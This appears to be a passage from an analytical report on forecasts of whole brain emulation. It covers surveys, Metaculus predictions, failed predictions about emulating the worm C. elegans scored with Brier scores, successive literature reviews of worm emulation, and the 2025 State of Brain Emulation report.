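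The 41% figure lies between two clusters of answers, one around 10% and the other around 75%. A statistical test supported this two-peaked pattern. Engram experts had a lower median than the COSYNE group, 30% against 50%, but with so few experts the difference could be due to chance.

The respondents also disagreed about what a scan would have to capture. Most (70.5%) agreed that memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and their strengths, rather than molecular details. But a majority thought that reading a memory from a preserved brain would require measuring the types and locations of individual biomolecules, at least in some places. The two views are compatible if measuring a connection's strength requires measuring its molecules.

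For each species, respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that at least one member would have been emulated. The table shows the median answers.

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

Respondents had to choose from a list of years in steps of ten up to 2095, followed only by 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never". An answer of 2125 could therefore mean any year from roughly 2110 to 2137.

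### How "Never" affects the median

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues do not explain how they counted "Never" when they calculated these medians. If they ranked it after 2200, the medians describe everyone who answered, but if they left it out, the medians are too early. For example, if 30% of respondents answered "Never" when asked for their 50% year for a human and were left out, 2125 would be the median for the other 70%, and only about 35% of all respondents would have chosen that year or an earlier one.

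The paper reports that 10.3% of respondents thought a human emulation had less than a 10% chance of ever being achievable. These are presumably the people who answered "Never" when asked for the year by which the chance would reach 10%. More must have doubted that it would ever reach 50% or 90%.

Many respondents' answers seem inconsistent. At least half gave a chance of 62% or less that an emulation with the original animal's memories was possible even in theory, given a complete structural map and recordings from the same animal. Yet the median year by which respondents gave a 90% chance of a human emulation was 2200. The survey defined an emulation as behaving indistinguishably from the brain it was based on, which would include its memories. Someone who gives 62% to the theoretical possibility can hardly be 90% confident of an emulation by any date, unless they expect some other kind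 of data to make up the difference.

The researchers may have left out the "Never" answers, or respondents may have had a looser idea of emulation when they gave dates. Some commented that the term was ambiguous. Respondents may also have assumed that emulation is possible when they gave dates, which would make 2125 a conditional forecast and the overall chance by that year roughly 0.62 × 0.5, or 31%.

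### The survey on digital minds

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience, with a capacity for welfare at least roughly as high as a typical human's. Digital minds would include conscious brain emulations and conscious AI systems. Most respondents were digital-minds researchers, specialists in AI research and policy, philosophers and other academics, or professional forecasters.

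The respondents considered brain simulations the type of system most likely to support experience in principle, but they expected the first digital mind to be an AI system built with machine learning. Their median probability for a digital mind of any kind was 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. These figures are not forecasts of emulation, and if machine learning is the most likely route to the first digital mind, most of the 50% for 2050 probably reflects the chance of a machine learning system rather than an emulation.

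About 89% of respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey thought digital minds of any kind were unlikely to arrive before AGI, which suggests that few expected a conscious human emulation to come first. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important.

### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' forecasts of future events. In October 2025, the combined median for Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073, from 173 forecasters. The range was January 2042 to 2207. Metaculus ranges cover the middle half of the combined forecast, as the breakdown for Metaculus' *If a whole human brain is successfully emulated by 2100* (2019) confirms, so the forecasters gave human brain emulation a 25% chance of arriving before 2042 and a 25% chance of arriving after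 2207, if ever.

In the same month, 434 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) gave a 1% chance that emulation will be the first route to "human-level digital intelligence". The question resolves "yes" only if a viable emulated human comes before any other digital system that matches people at most core cognitive abilities. If neither has succeeded before 2060, the question gets no answer. The 1% is therefore conditional on one of them succeeding before then. It is consistent with a human emulation in the 2040s, provided that another form of AI reaches human level first.

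Another Metaculus question, by will_aldred (2024), is whether human mind uploading will happen within five years after AGI. In November 2025 the forecast was again 1%. The 2026 LessWrong memo estimated that the unavoidable physical work would take 7 to 20 months once superintelligent AI existed. The difference between AGI and superintelligence may explain part of the gap, but the Metaculus forecasters evidently expect a much longer delay than the memo's author does.

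Forecasts for the worm are harder to reconcile. In October 2025, in a list alongside Metaculus' *Will a exascale volume of connectome be mapped* (2021), 115 forecasters gave a 33% chance that top computational neuroscientists would be satisfied before 2030 that someone had uploaded a worm. Another ten gave a median of 2063 for a model that reproduces the worm's full range of behaviour with at least 90% accuracy, and a 25% chance before 2044. The first group may have given a higher chance for an earlier date because scientists would be satisfied with much less than the full range of behaviour, but the two groups may also have disagreed. By August 2026, the median on the second question, Metaculus' *When will a digital model of the C. elegans nervous system*, had moved from 2063 to 2050, with only four more forecasters.

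### Why the dates differ

Neuroscientists and Metaculus forecasters disagree more about the next few decades than the gap between 2073 and 2125 suggests. The neuroscientists' median date for a 10% chance of human emulation is 2075, when the Metaculus forecast is already above 50%. Some experts are more doubtful. In an article that Slashdot reposted as *Uploading the Human Mind Could One Day Become a Reality, Predicts Neuroscientist*, the writer says they would be "shocked" if uploading worked within 100 years but thinks it might happen in 200.

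Metaculus forecasters choose their own questions, so those who answer questions about emulation probably follow AI more closely than the average neuroscientist does. Someone who expects AI to transform research within decades has a reason to put much of the probability of emulation before 2050. Neither group had to state its assumptions about AI, so both groups' dates combine views about brains with views about AI.

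Specialist knowledge within neuroscience seems to matter less. Respondents to the neuroscientist survey who rated themselves as experts on memory, preservation or neural modelling gave much the same estimates for preserved brains as everyone else. Respondents' own estimates correlated strongly (0.76) with what they thought others would answer, which suggests that many neuroscientists don't realise how divided their field is.

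The forecasts are also for different kinds of emulation. The neuroscientists gave dates for an emulation that behaves like the particular brain it came from, whereas Schons's late-2040s date is for a generic human brain. Schons's date and Sandberg's median of 2064 are conditional.

Finally, forecasters have little to gain from being right about such distant events. The COSYNE respondents were paid $20 for a survey of about 20 minutes, regardless of their answers. The Metaculus question on human emulation stays open until the end of 2100 and is scheduled to resolve in 2300, so today's forecasters are unlikely to live to see their scores unless emulation comes early.

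Forecasts with little at stake can also go stale. In October 2024, the forecast on Metaculus' *By 2030, will C. elegans be uploaded* was 30%, from 112 forecasters. A year later it was 33%, from 115. If nothing else changes, the chance of an event before a fixed deadline should fall as the deadline approaches. With a constant chance of success per year, a 30% chance over 5.2 years becomes:

1 − 0.7^(4.2 ÷ 5.2) ≈ 25%

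The forecasters may have had good reasons for optimism, since 2025 brought new maps and recordings. But only three people joined in a year, so most of the others may never have revisited their answers.

### Dalrymple's worm

Predictions with short deadlines are easier to check. In 2011 David Dalrymple was starting a project at MIT to emulate the worm. He planned to run thousands of perturbation experiments, using a statistical model to choose what to try next. He wrote on LessWrong that he expected to finish in two or three years. When another user asked him to be more precise, he gave a 76% chance that a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system would exist on 8 June 2014, and a 99.8% chance for 1 January 2020.

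No such simulation existed on either date. The Brier score measures how far off a probability was:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Dalrymple's two scores are:

2014: (0.76 − 0)² ≈ 0.58

2020: (0.998 − 0)² ≈ 0.996

Forecasters minimise their expected Brier score by stating the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p, their expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest (best) when p equals q.

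The two misses are not independent, because a worm simulation that was finished by 2014 would presumably still have existed in 2020. Dalrymple's numbers left a 24% chance of failure by the first date and 0.2% by the second. Even if the project missed the first deadline, they implied a 99.2% chance of success within the next five and a half years:

(0.998 − 0.76) ÷ 0.24 ≈ 0.992

Other users objected at the time, and one suspected the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. Dalrymple agreed that he was probably committing it, but said that knowing about the fallacy did not stop him from committing it. He had estimated about a 0.16% chance that the problem was hard enough to take eight years, and a 0.04% chance of a disruption to science or civilisation.

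A different user gave a 90% chance that nobody would have emulated the worm by 2015. The user reasoned from how PhD projects usually go rather than from knowledge of worms: new students are usually far too optimistic and often graduate with something quite different from what they had planned. Nobody succeeded by 2015, and the forecast had given success a 10% chance, so its Brier score is 0.1², or 0.01.

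Dalrymple declined to define "complete" or "functional" formally, because his test was whether the result satisfied him. This vagueness did not matter, because no result came close to either. He left the project in 2012, partly for lack of money, according to *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years*. His forecasts still count as misses, because he did not make them conditional on funding and should have allowed for the chance of losing it.

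Others also had optimistic plans for the worm. Asterisk's *We can must and will simulate nematode brains* recalls a new year's resolution from 2010 to simulate the worm's whole brain. In 2015, the coordinator of the open-source project OpenWorm estimated that it was only 20 to 30% of the way to its goal. Kaufman, who proposed the test with trained worms, later wrote that in 2011 he had expected someone to pass it by about 2021.

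### Markram's ten years

The best-known failed prediction came from Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne who had launched the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to build detailed simulations of brain tissue. At a TED conference in July 2009, he said it was possible to build a human brain within ten years.

In 2015 the Blue Brain Project published its main result from that decade, a simulation of about 31,000 neurons in roughly a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. The simulated neurons had realistic shapes and electrical properties, but the researchers generated most of the wiring from statistical rules. The human brain has almost 2.8 million times as many neurons.

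In 2013 the European Union gave Markram a chance to try on a larger scale when it chose his Human Brain Project as a flagship research programme, with a planned budget of about a billion euros over ten years. The next year hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticizing the project's aims and management. Markram lost control of the project, which shifted towards shared tools and data. When it ended in 2023, after spending about 600 million euros, it had produced brain atlases, computers with brain-inspired hardware and a research platform called EBRAINS, but not a simulated human brain. The prediction therefore failed even if the ten years are counted from the start of the funding in 2013.

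Markram gave no probability, so his claim has no Brier score. If he had meant 90%, the score would be 0.81. He could also say he claimed only that the work was possible, not that it would happen.

### What a few misses can show

Even when a forecaster's probabilities are accurate, 24% of their 76% forecasts will fail, so Dalrymple's first miss proves little by itself. A 99.8% forecast should fail only once in 500, so his second miss is strong evidence that he was overconfident about this project. Neither miss shows that today's forecasters, who have better data and different methods, are equally overconfident.

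Testing forecasters as a group would take many more results. Even 25 independent forecasts would barely be enough to tell whether events they rate at 70% happen 70% of the time or only 50%, because the share that comes true would typically vary by about ten percentage points through luck alone. Only a handful of dated predictions about whole brain emulation have come due, and several concern the same worm, so they are not fully independent.

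The failed predictions are also a biased sample. Predictions that emulation would arrive by 2014 or 2019 have had time to fail, while a prediction of 2125 could have been proved wrong so far only if someone had already succeeded. The list of failures would therefore consist almost entirely of optimistic predictions even if pessimistic ones were just as unreliable. The record is a reason to distrust researchers' deadlines for their own projects, especially those stated with near certainty, but it gives little reason to prefer a forecast of 2125 to one of 2073.

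### Predictions still open

Several predictions should come due within the next decade.

| Prediction | Who made it | Due |
|---|---|---|
| A mouse emulation | Eon Systems | About 2028 |
| A worm upload that satisfies top computational neuroscientists (33%) | Metaculus forecasters | Before 2030 |
| A mapping cost of about $1 per neuron | *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* | 2030 |
| A worm model that predicts how every neuron responds when one is stimulated (25%) | Metaculus forecasters | Before 2031 |
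| A whole mouse connectome for $100 million | Schons | About 2031 |
| Public release of an "exascale" connectome (58%) | Metaculus forecasters | June 2031 |
| An accurate fly emulation | Schons | 2029–2034 |

Not all of these forecasts will produce a clear result. The 25% forecast, from Metaculus' *Assuming the neuronal input-output FRO is funded by 2025*, applies only if a proposed research organisation received its funding by 2025. Schons's estimate for the mouse connectome is about what he thinks researchers could do, so it will remain untested if nobody pays for the work.

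Eon has the boldest target, a mouse emulation within two years, which means by about March 2028 if the period began with its fly announcement. The neuroscientists' median date for even a 10% chance of a mouse emulation is 2045. Eon would also need either a mouse connectome about three years before Schons thinks one could be ready or another way to fill in the missing wiring. Without an agreed test, a claimed mouse emulation could also lead to the same argument as Eon's fly.

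The worm question will allow a more useful comparison, because the two groups of forecasters disagree and the deadline is close. The neuroscientists' median date for a 10% chance is 2035, so their chance for 2030 should be below 10%, against 33% on Metaculus. If nobody has uploaded a worm by 2030, the Metaculus forecast will get a Brier score of 0.11 and the neuroscientists' forecast 0.01 or less, where lower is better. If somebody has, Metaculus will score 0.45 and the neuroscientists at least 0.81. The comparison will be imperfect, since an uploaded worm could satisfy top computational neuroscientists without behaving exactly like the animal it came from.

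## Literature reviews of the field, from 2011 to 2025

Forecasters who don't work in neuroscience have to rely on other people's reviews of the research. In 2011, 2014 and 2021, members of the forum LessWrong reviewed attempts to emulate the worm, and two of the three reviews drew conclusions about how far away human emulation was. None of the reviewers worked on worms, and readers who did soon supplied work and explanations that the 2011 and 2021 reviews had missed. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues' 2025 report is much broader and drew on dozens of specialists, but it also has gaps and mistakes.

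### Kaufman's two versions of 2011

In *Whole Brain Emulation: Looking At Progress On C. elgans* (2011), Kaufman asked why nobody had managed to upload the worm *C. elegans*, although biologists had studied it for decades and had known its wiring since 1986. He chose the worm because the human brain is so large that progress towards emulating it is hard to judge.

Kaufman found three projects that had aimed at a complete simulation. NemaSys, at the University of Oregon, was a late-1990s plan to model every neuron, the body and all the senses, but he found no paper describing a finished simulation and could not tell whether the project was ever funded. The Perfect C. elegans Project released an initial report in 1998 and apparently nothing more. The Virtual C. elegans project at Hiroshima University, the work by Suzuki and colleagues described earlier, got furthest, with a simulated worm that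 backed away from a poke on the head. Kaufman concluded that human emulation was "probably hundreds of years" away.

When a reader asked how he had arrived at that figure, he explained his reasoning, which amounts to this formula:

years to human emulation = 100 × (years already spent on the worm + years still needed) ÷ 10

He counted 25 years since the connectome and assumed another ten, for a total of 35. He multiplied this by 100 because he guessed that a human would take 100 times as much discovery and innovation as a worm. He then divided by 10 to allow for the extra people who would join after a success with the worm, which gives 350 years.

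Stephen Larson and David Dalrymple replied that they were each working on the problem. Larson also pointed out two recent models of the worm's body that Kaufman had missed. Kaufman included all of this in a revised version on his own site, *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* (2011), which ends with a milder forecast: "I don't think we'll be uploading anyone in this century."

When asked what he had learned from the comments, Kaufman said that hearing about the active projects had not changed his view of how difficult or distant emulation was. The revised version still contains the formula, but uses 15 years of past work instead of 25 because he now counted from the first simulation projects rather than from the connectome. That change alone lowers the result from 350 years to 250. Both versions leave out a 1991 model of worm locomotion by Ernst Niebur and Paul Erdös, where the history in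 Asterisk begins. Counting from that model would give 300 years.

Each additional year of past work on the worm therefore adds ten years to the human forecast, and the multiplier of 100 is no more certain. One reader compared the problem to the Human Genome Project, where most of the work went into developing methods that made the rest go quickly. Kaufman replied that methods developed for the worm would not transfer well, because worms are transparent, thin enough for chemicals to reach every cell, and limited in what they sense, do and learn. He agreed that this was not strong evidence.

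### Two projects with different plans

Larson's project, OpenWorm, grew out of the 2010 New Year's resolution that the engineer Giovanni Idili had posted on Twitter. Larson, then a graduate student in San Diego, saw it, and by early 2011 the two had a team of volunteers. They planned to assemble everything known about the worm into one open-source model and fill in the gaps later. Larson argued that researchers were collecting data without a common framework, and that a simulation would at least show them what was missing.

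Dalrymple thought that existing data, however well organised, could not produce a working simulation of a worm. He compared the connectome to a circuit diagram that shows the wires but none of the component symbols. For the perturbation experiments in his MIT project, Nemaload, he planned to engineer worms whose neurons glowed when active and responded to light.

Kaufman also consulted Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist interested in emulation, who passed on a warning from David Hall, one of the main experts on the worm's anatomy. Researchers did not know whether many of the worm's synapses excited or inhibited the next neuron, and Hall advised against spending time on simulations until they had better data. Hayworth suspected that a well-studied piece of mammalian brain, such as the retina, would be easier. Larson disagreed because no one had a connectome of the retina, experts still argued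 about its cell types, and experiments on it cost far more than experiments on worms.

Neither project produced an emulation. OpenWorm held its first conference in 2013 and kept publishing after Dalrymple gave up. Zanichelli and colleagues write that by 2018 its simulated worm could crawl in a basic way, but signals passed only from the nervous system to the body, so the worm could not react to what its body was doing. Electrical recordings existed for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the team had to use many values from other species.

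### The 2014 update

In late 2014 several news outlets reported that scientists had uploaded a worm. A typical headline, in Smithsonian magazine, was *We've Put a Worm's Mind in a Lego Robot's Body*. Kaufman's *We Haven’t Uploaded Worms* explained why this was wrong. As far as he could tell, the robot's programmer, Tim Busbice, had set the strength of every connection to either +1 or −1 instead of measuring it. No simulation at the time used connection strengths taken from a particular worm. None could change its connection strengths either, so none could learn.

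This review was better than the first because it named two missing capabilities that readers could look for in later work, and it proposed the test with trained worms described earlier. One weakness is Kaufman's claim that every worm has the same fixed pattern of connections. Later connectomes showed that 40–50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms, even though mostly the same neurons touch each other. An upload of a particular worm would therefore need that worm's wiring as well as its connection strengths.

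One reader also doubted that a single number could describe a synapse and suggested that neuropeptides played a part, which the 2023 stimulation experiments later supported. Another pointed out that the robot's simple threshold neurons were probably a bad model of worm neurons, few of which spike.

Some years later a reader asked for an update. Kaufman searched Google Scholar for "c elegans emulation" from 2015 onwards and saw nothing relevant except a 2019 paper on why no whole-brain simulation had succeeded. He skimmed it and reasoned that it would have cited any breakthrough. But few biologists who record from worms or map their synapses call their work emulation, so his search was likely to miss most of the relevant progress.

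### "No progress" in October 2021

The next review, *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years*, appeared on LessWrong on 1 October 2021. It was the first post there by a user called niconiconi, who had first read about worm emulation on Wikipedia ten years earlier and wondered why it seemed stuck. In it, niconiconi followed up the two projects from 2011, found that neither had produced a working simulation, and repeated Kaufman's original "probably hundreds of years" without the milder wording of his revision.

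Three updates followed as readers responded:

- The first added Kaufman's 2014 explanation, along with a remark by Dalrymple that a million dollars of initial funding would have saved his project. From these, niconiconi concluded that the technology for recording from living worms remained undeveloped and that there was no money to develop it.
- The second added an account of a workshop held in 2020 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. A participant recalled a speaker, whom niconiconi identified as Dalrymple, describing a failed attempt to model the worm. The speaker thought the necessary technology could now be built but that nobody was interested in building it.
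- The third directed readers to comments by Dalrymple and others that contradicted much of the original post.

The post received over 200 votes, and the site's editors promoted it. In a later note, niconiconi explained that the post had been a request for information, not a forecast, and admitted that the original research was incomplete. Niconiconi had missed the 2014 review and the 2020 account, although both were on LessWrong, and wrote that they would have been more patient if they had known how many people would read the post.

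Even after its updates, the post incorrectly says that nobody had recorded Dalrymple's two predictions on the website PredictionBook. The 2011 discussion contains links to both entries, and a reader there later reported that the predictions had been judged wrong.

### What Dalrymple and other readers supplied

Dalrymple's explanation was mainly a lack of effort. He had needed about a million dollars and raised roughly a tenth of it. After he stopped, hardly anyone worked on the problem from 2014 to 2017. He was not certain why no established laboratory had taken it over. He thought the project offered a career academic too little reward for the risk, although one of the obstacles had eased since about 2018. By 2020 one PhD student at MIT, Michael Skuhersky, was explicitly pursuing the same goal.

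Dalrymple disagreed that nothing had happened, since whole-brain imaging had advanced a great deal since 2011. But he could not find a publication that combined it with controlled stimulation of individual cells, which he considered necessary for working out what each neuron does. Randi and colleagues published that experiment in 2023, and their results supported his view that the connectome is a poor guide to neural activity.

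Another reader, Delton, described a small project at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory that improved on Busbice's robot. The project's simulated worm reversed when it bumped into a wall. Its neurons were simple spiking units, and the strength of each connection depended on the number of synapses. Delton called this method crude and believed that summer interns had done the work. Shiu and colleagues later used nearly the same method in their fly model, with far better data and much more testing.

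Nemaload lacked technology as well as money. Before whole-brain imaging, researchers measured the electrical properties of neurons with fine electrodes, and according to Asterisk they could measure only about three neurons at once. Even with a full budget, Dalrymple would have had to start without the new family of much brighter calcium indicators that arrived between 2013 and 2015, and without the faster microscopes that arrived in 2014 and 2015. Stimulating and recording with light in the same animal was also a problem, because the light used for one could interfere with the other. In 2023 researchers described a strain of worm engineered to avoid this.

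The two explanations therefore apply mainly to different periods. Until about 2015 the tools were inadequate. After that, much better tools existed, but few people used them for this purpose, and some technical problems remained. A well-funded project starting in 2015 might have produced something like the 2023 atlas several years earlier.

### Worm research published before October 2021

The 2021 review covered two projects, but its title makes a claim about the whole subject. Zanichelli and colleagues' chapter on the worm cites many papers that were available when niconiconi wrote the review. The table lists the main papers and compares them with the review's conclusions.

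| Published | Work | Effect on the 2021 conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Near-complete wiring diagram of the body's nervous system | None, since the review already treated the wiring as known |
| 2012–2019 | Studies that used light to control neurons in circuits for smell, movement and memory | Small: the method worked, but on a few neurons at a time |
| 2014 | Calcium imaging of the whole brain | Large: contradicts the claim that recording technology was undeveloped |
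| 2018 | OpenWorm's combined model of neurons and body | Moderate: a simulated worm could crawl, without feedback from its body |
| 2019 | Improved voltage indicators | Small: recordings covered few cells |
| 2019 | New connectomes of both sexes, with strengths estimated from the size of synapses | Moderate: a first estimate of the missing strengths, though not a measurement of their effect |
| 2020 | Expansion microscopy adapted to worms | Small so far: the worm's tough outer layer makes it unreliable |
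| 2021 | NeuroPAL, a colour code that identifies almost every neuron in a living worm | Large: allows researchers to combine recordings from many animals |
| 2021 | Connectomes from several worms at five stages of development | Moderate: shows how wiring changes with age and differs between individuals |

The two entries marked "large" concern recording. In 2014 Robert Prevedel and colleagues imaged calcium activity throughout the worm's brain. One difficulty was telling which glowing spot was which neuron, especially as the worm bent and moved. NeuroPAL, which Eviatar Yemini and colleagues published in 2021, solved most of this problem by giving the neurons distinctive combinations of colours. Researchers who can identify a neuron can stimulate it in one worm, record from it in another, and combine the results in a single model.

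This makes the title wrong, as well as the statement that recording technology remained undeveloped. But the technology was immature, and recordings of the worm were still incomplete four years later.

The review's narrower claim, that nobody could upload a worm, was correct, and the papers in the table don't change that. None of them reports the connection strengths of a living worm or a model that learns as a worm does. The 2019 estimates come from counting how many slices of tissue each synapse spans, which measures anatomy rather than activity.

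The review was also too harsh on OpenWorm. The project had fallen far short of its goal of a complete worm, but the Chinese team that published an embodied worm model in 2024 built it partly from OpenWorm's neuron shapes, synapse models and three-dimensional body, and added the sensory feedback that OpenWorm lacked. Reviewers who count only finished emulations will miss what failed projects contribute to later ones.

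The forecast of "hundreds of years" loses most of its support. Kaufman had based it on a long period without success, and niconiconi extended that period by a decade without checking how much had changed during it. The earlier papers show that one of the main obstacles had shrunk considerably, though they do not justify any particular alternative date.

### Is the worm a good indicator?

Kaufman focuses on the worm because it is the easy version of the problem. It has the fewest neurons of any commonly studied animal, its body is transparent, and a laboratory can breed thousands of nearly identical worms cheaply. Anyone who claims that a scan and enough computing power will produce a human emulation should be able to show this working on a worm first. If they can't, some necessary knowledge is missing, and emulating a larger brain probably requires at least as much of it.

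One objection is that the worm may be unusually hard to emulate for its size. Zanichelli and colleagues call its research community the most mature of any species for emulation, but they warn that results may not transfer to mammals, partly because the worm relies little on spikes and heavily on chemical signals outside its synapses. Hayworth thinks a larger but better understood system might be emulated first. The fly models partly support this view, since they have a better record than the worm models, though on easier questions.

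The objection about effort is more damaging to Kaufman's inference. A reader of the 2021 review illustrated it with rockets. Airliners were landing automatically by 1964. If a poorly funded laboratory had promised in 1970 to land a rocket upright by 1980 and failed, nobody should have concluded that the feat was centuries away. The reader said SpaceX first succeeded in 2015, but another reader pointed out that an experimental rocket, the DC-X, had done it in 1993 for about $60 million.

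Some invented numbers show how much effort matters. Suppose emulating a worm is either moderately difficult, so that a properly funded project has an 80% chance of succeeding within ten years, or very difficult, so that the chance is 10%. If such a project definitely took place, the chances of seeing no success would be:

Moderately difficult: 1 − 0.8 = 0.20

Very difficult: 1 − 0.1 = 0.90

Failure would then be 4.5 times as likely if the problem is very difficult, and a person who started at 50% for "very difficult" should move to 82%. But if there was only a one in ten chance that anyone would fund such a project, the figures become:

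Moderately difficult: 1 − (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.92

Very difficult: 1 − (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.99

The same person should now change their estimate only from 50% to 52%. Judging by Dalrymple's account of his budget and of the years when hardly anyone worked on the problem, the decade after 2011 was much closer to the second case.

A lack of effort still matters to a forecast of dates, because a problem that nobody funds will stay unsolved even if it is fairly easy. In 2025 there was still no research organisation dedicated to emulating the worm. The history of worm emulation is therefore better evidence about funding and incentives than about how hard brains are to emulate. A forecaster who uses it to predict human emulation has to ask whether the same neglect will continue, particularly since emulating a human would attract much more interest than emulating a worm.

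### From one species to the whole field

In May 2023 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, held a workshop in Oxford on whole brain emulation and published a report on the discussions. The workshop covered emulation in general, which matters because a review of a single species can't show whether its problems are typical. The organizers started from the possibility that advanced AI might arrive soon, and asked whether anyone could speed up emulation enough for it to make AI safer. A workshop brings out unpublished knowledge, which is useful in a small field. But its coverage depends on who attends, and people who accept an invitation to discuss speeding up emulation probably think it more feasible than the average neuroscientist does.

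The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025, which earlier sections use for definitions and data, began in November 2024, when Schons and Isaak Freeman, a doctoral student, set out to write an article about emulation. Schons recalls on the project's page that they soon realised they had no basis for half of their claims. The relevant results were scattered over hundreds of papers, the roadmaps were out of date, and specialists shared much of what they knew only in private conversation. Their notes grew into a 175-page technical report, which they posted as a preprint in October 2025 and in final form in January 2026. The money came from Schons's own company, the funder Fieldcrest and the Foresight Institute.

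The five authors had help from many others in a small field. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, or perhaps 5,000 if neighbouring areas count. They thank 39 people by name in the preprint, and the project's page puts the number of contributors at 41. These include Hayworth, Sandberg and Skuhersky, the student Dalrymple mentioned in 2021. With this help, the authors are much less likely to have missed a major dataset, as niconiconi did.

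The contributors also have interests of their own. They include Andregg of Eon Systems, in which Shiu, one of the five authors, owns shares. Most contributors have built careers on the methods under review, and people who think the whole enterprise is misguided are less likely to spend hours helping. The authors disclose the shareholding and their use of language models to search for and summarise papers, draft some sections and extract data. They write that they checked all of the output.

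The project's best protection against mistakes is that other people can check its data. Its public repository holds 24 datasets with 2,086 data points, and the formulas behind a calculator that estimates the cost of emulating a chosen species. Readers can propose corrections to the numbers, and to the project's ratings of brain models, by editing a text file. The ratings involve a good deal of judgement, and some of the rated features were missing from every model.

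### What the 2025 report leaves out

The review covers five species and is explicitly not exhaustive. It leaves out others that neuroscientists study, including bees, ants, rats, marmosets and macaques. The gap between mouse and human is especially wide, and monkeys would be the natural intermediate step.

The report also treats neuromodulation and plasticity only briefly, and does not discuss gene activity and proteins in detail. If a faithful emulation needs such data, the report's trends in recording and mapping cover only some of the prerequisites. The report excludes consciousness, ethics and the preservation of personality, so it cannot settle forecasts that depend on an emulation being the same person as the original.

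### What its authors conclude

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* calls the shortage of experimental data the main barrier. It also lists three other problems that affect every species: researchers have no agreed way to evaluate an emulation, they do not know which biological details it must include, and they will be able to map large brains long before they can record from all the neurons in one.

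For the worm, the authors go further than any of the LessWrong reviewers by listing the missing measurements and suggesting projects to supply them, such as mapping the connectomes of a hundred worms. One study they describe can be used to estimate how much recording would be enough for a particular goal. In 2024 Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict the neurons' subsequent activity. The predictions remained accurate for about 20 time steps of 0.7 seconds each. For one type of network, each doubling of the data reduced the error by a factor of about 1.57.

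Predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, means going nine times as far. If the length of a good prediction grows as fast as the error shrinks, the number of doublings, d, follows from:

1.57ᵈ = 9, so d ≈ 4.9

Since 2^4.9 is about 30, the researchers would need about 30 times as much data, or roughly 8,400 worms. This estimate assumes that a trend observed in at most 284 worms continues far beyond that number. The networks are also simulations, and more data would not make them emulations. Still, readers can use a figure like this to judge whether a project is within reach, which they can't do with a report of "no progress".

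The authors recommend collecting recordings, wiring and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish and flies to find out which details matter, while developing cheaper methods for mammals. They think this work suits dedicated organisations with long-term funding better than university laboratories working separately. Larson had reached a similar view by 2021, when he called for an equivalent of the Allen Institute for worm research. Dalrymple had in effect made the same point when he explained why academics had not continued his project.

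### Mistakes and late arrivals

The authors give two different sizes for the same piece of human brain, the cubic millimetre of cortex mapped in 2024. In the text of the preprint it is 0.00007% of the whole brain, and in a table a few pages later it is 0.000001%. Their own figure for the volume of a human brain, 1 to 1.5 million cubic millimetres, shows which is right:

1 ÷ 1,500,000 ≈ 0.00000067, or 0.000067%

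1 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.000001, or 0.0001%

The smaller percentage is probably the second result written with a percent sign but not multiplied by 100. It makes the remaining task look about 70 times larger than it is. If a forecaster assumed that the volume researchers can map doubles every four years, this error alone would delay their predicted date for a human connectome by about 25 years. The report's website gives only the correct figure.

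The preprint and the website also give different figures for the computing power needed to run a mouse brain. The preprint gives about 0.1 petaflops (10¹⁴ operations per second), while the website gives 5 to 10 petaflops, at least 50 times as much. On processing speed alone, two of the H100 processors mentioned earlier would be enough for the preprint's figure, and about 150 would be enough for the website's. A large project could afford either, so the conclusion that computing is not the main obstacle still holds.

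The worm chapter does not reconcile two claims about how much worms differ. It says that mapping more worms may have limited scientific value because the animals are so alike, but the proposal to map a hundred of them is a response to evidence that up to half of their connections differ. Which claim is more relevant depends on whether the goal is to emulate a generic worm or a particular one.

The review has 39 named contributors, but its account was already incomplete by publication. According to a note in its table of connectomes, two more mapping projects appeared during editing.

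## How gaps in a review distort a forecast

When a review reports no progress, either there was none or the reviewer missed it. How much this should change a forecast depends on the search's recall (the share of relevant studies it found) and on how much people had worked on the problem.

### What an empty search is worth

The numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that someone has published a substantial advance towards emulating the worm. If nobody has, any search for it will come up empty. If somebody has, a search with recall r will miss it with probability 1 − r. After an empty search, the chance that the advance exists is therefore:

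0.5 × (1 − r) ÷ (0.5 × (1 − r) + 0.5)

With 90% recall this is 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9%, far below the starting 50%. With 40% recall it is 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or 37.5%, which is much closer to the starting point. The table gives the same calculation for other starting points.

| Recall | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 9% | 29% |
| 40% | 13% | 37.5% | 71% |
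| 20% | 17% | 44% | 76% |

Recall is the share of all relevant studies that a search finds, but a forecaster needs to know how likely the search was to find a particular kind of study. A search could find 90% of the papers on worm neuroscience and still miss all those on voltage imaging if the searcher didn't know the term.

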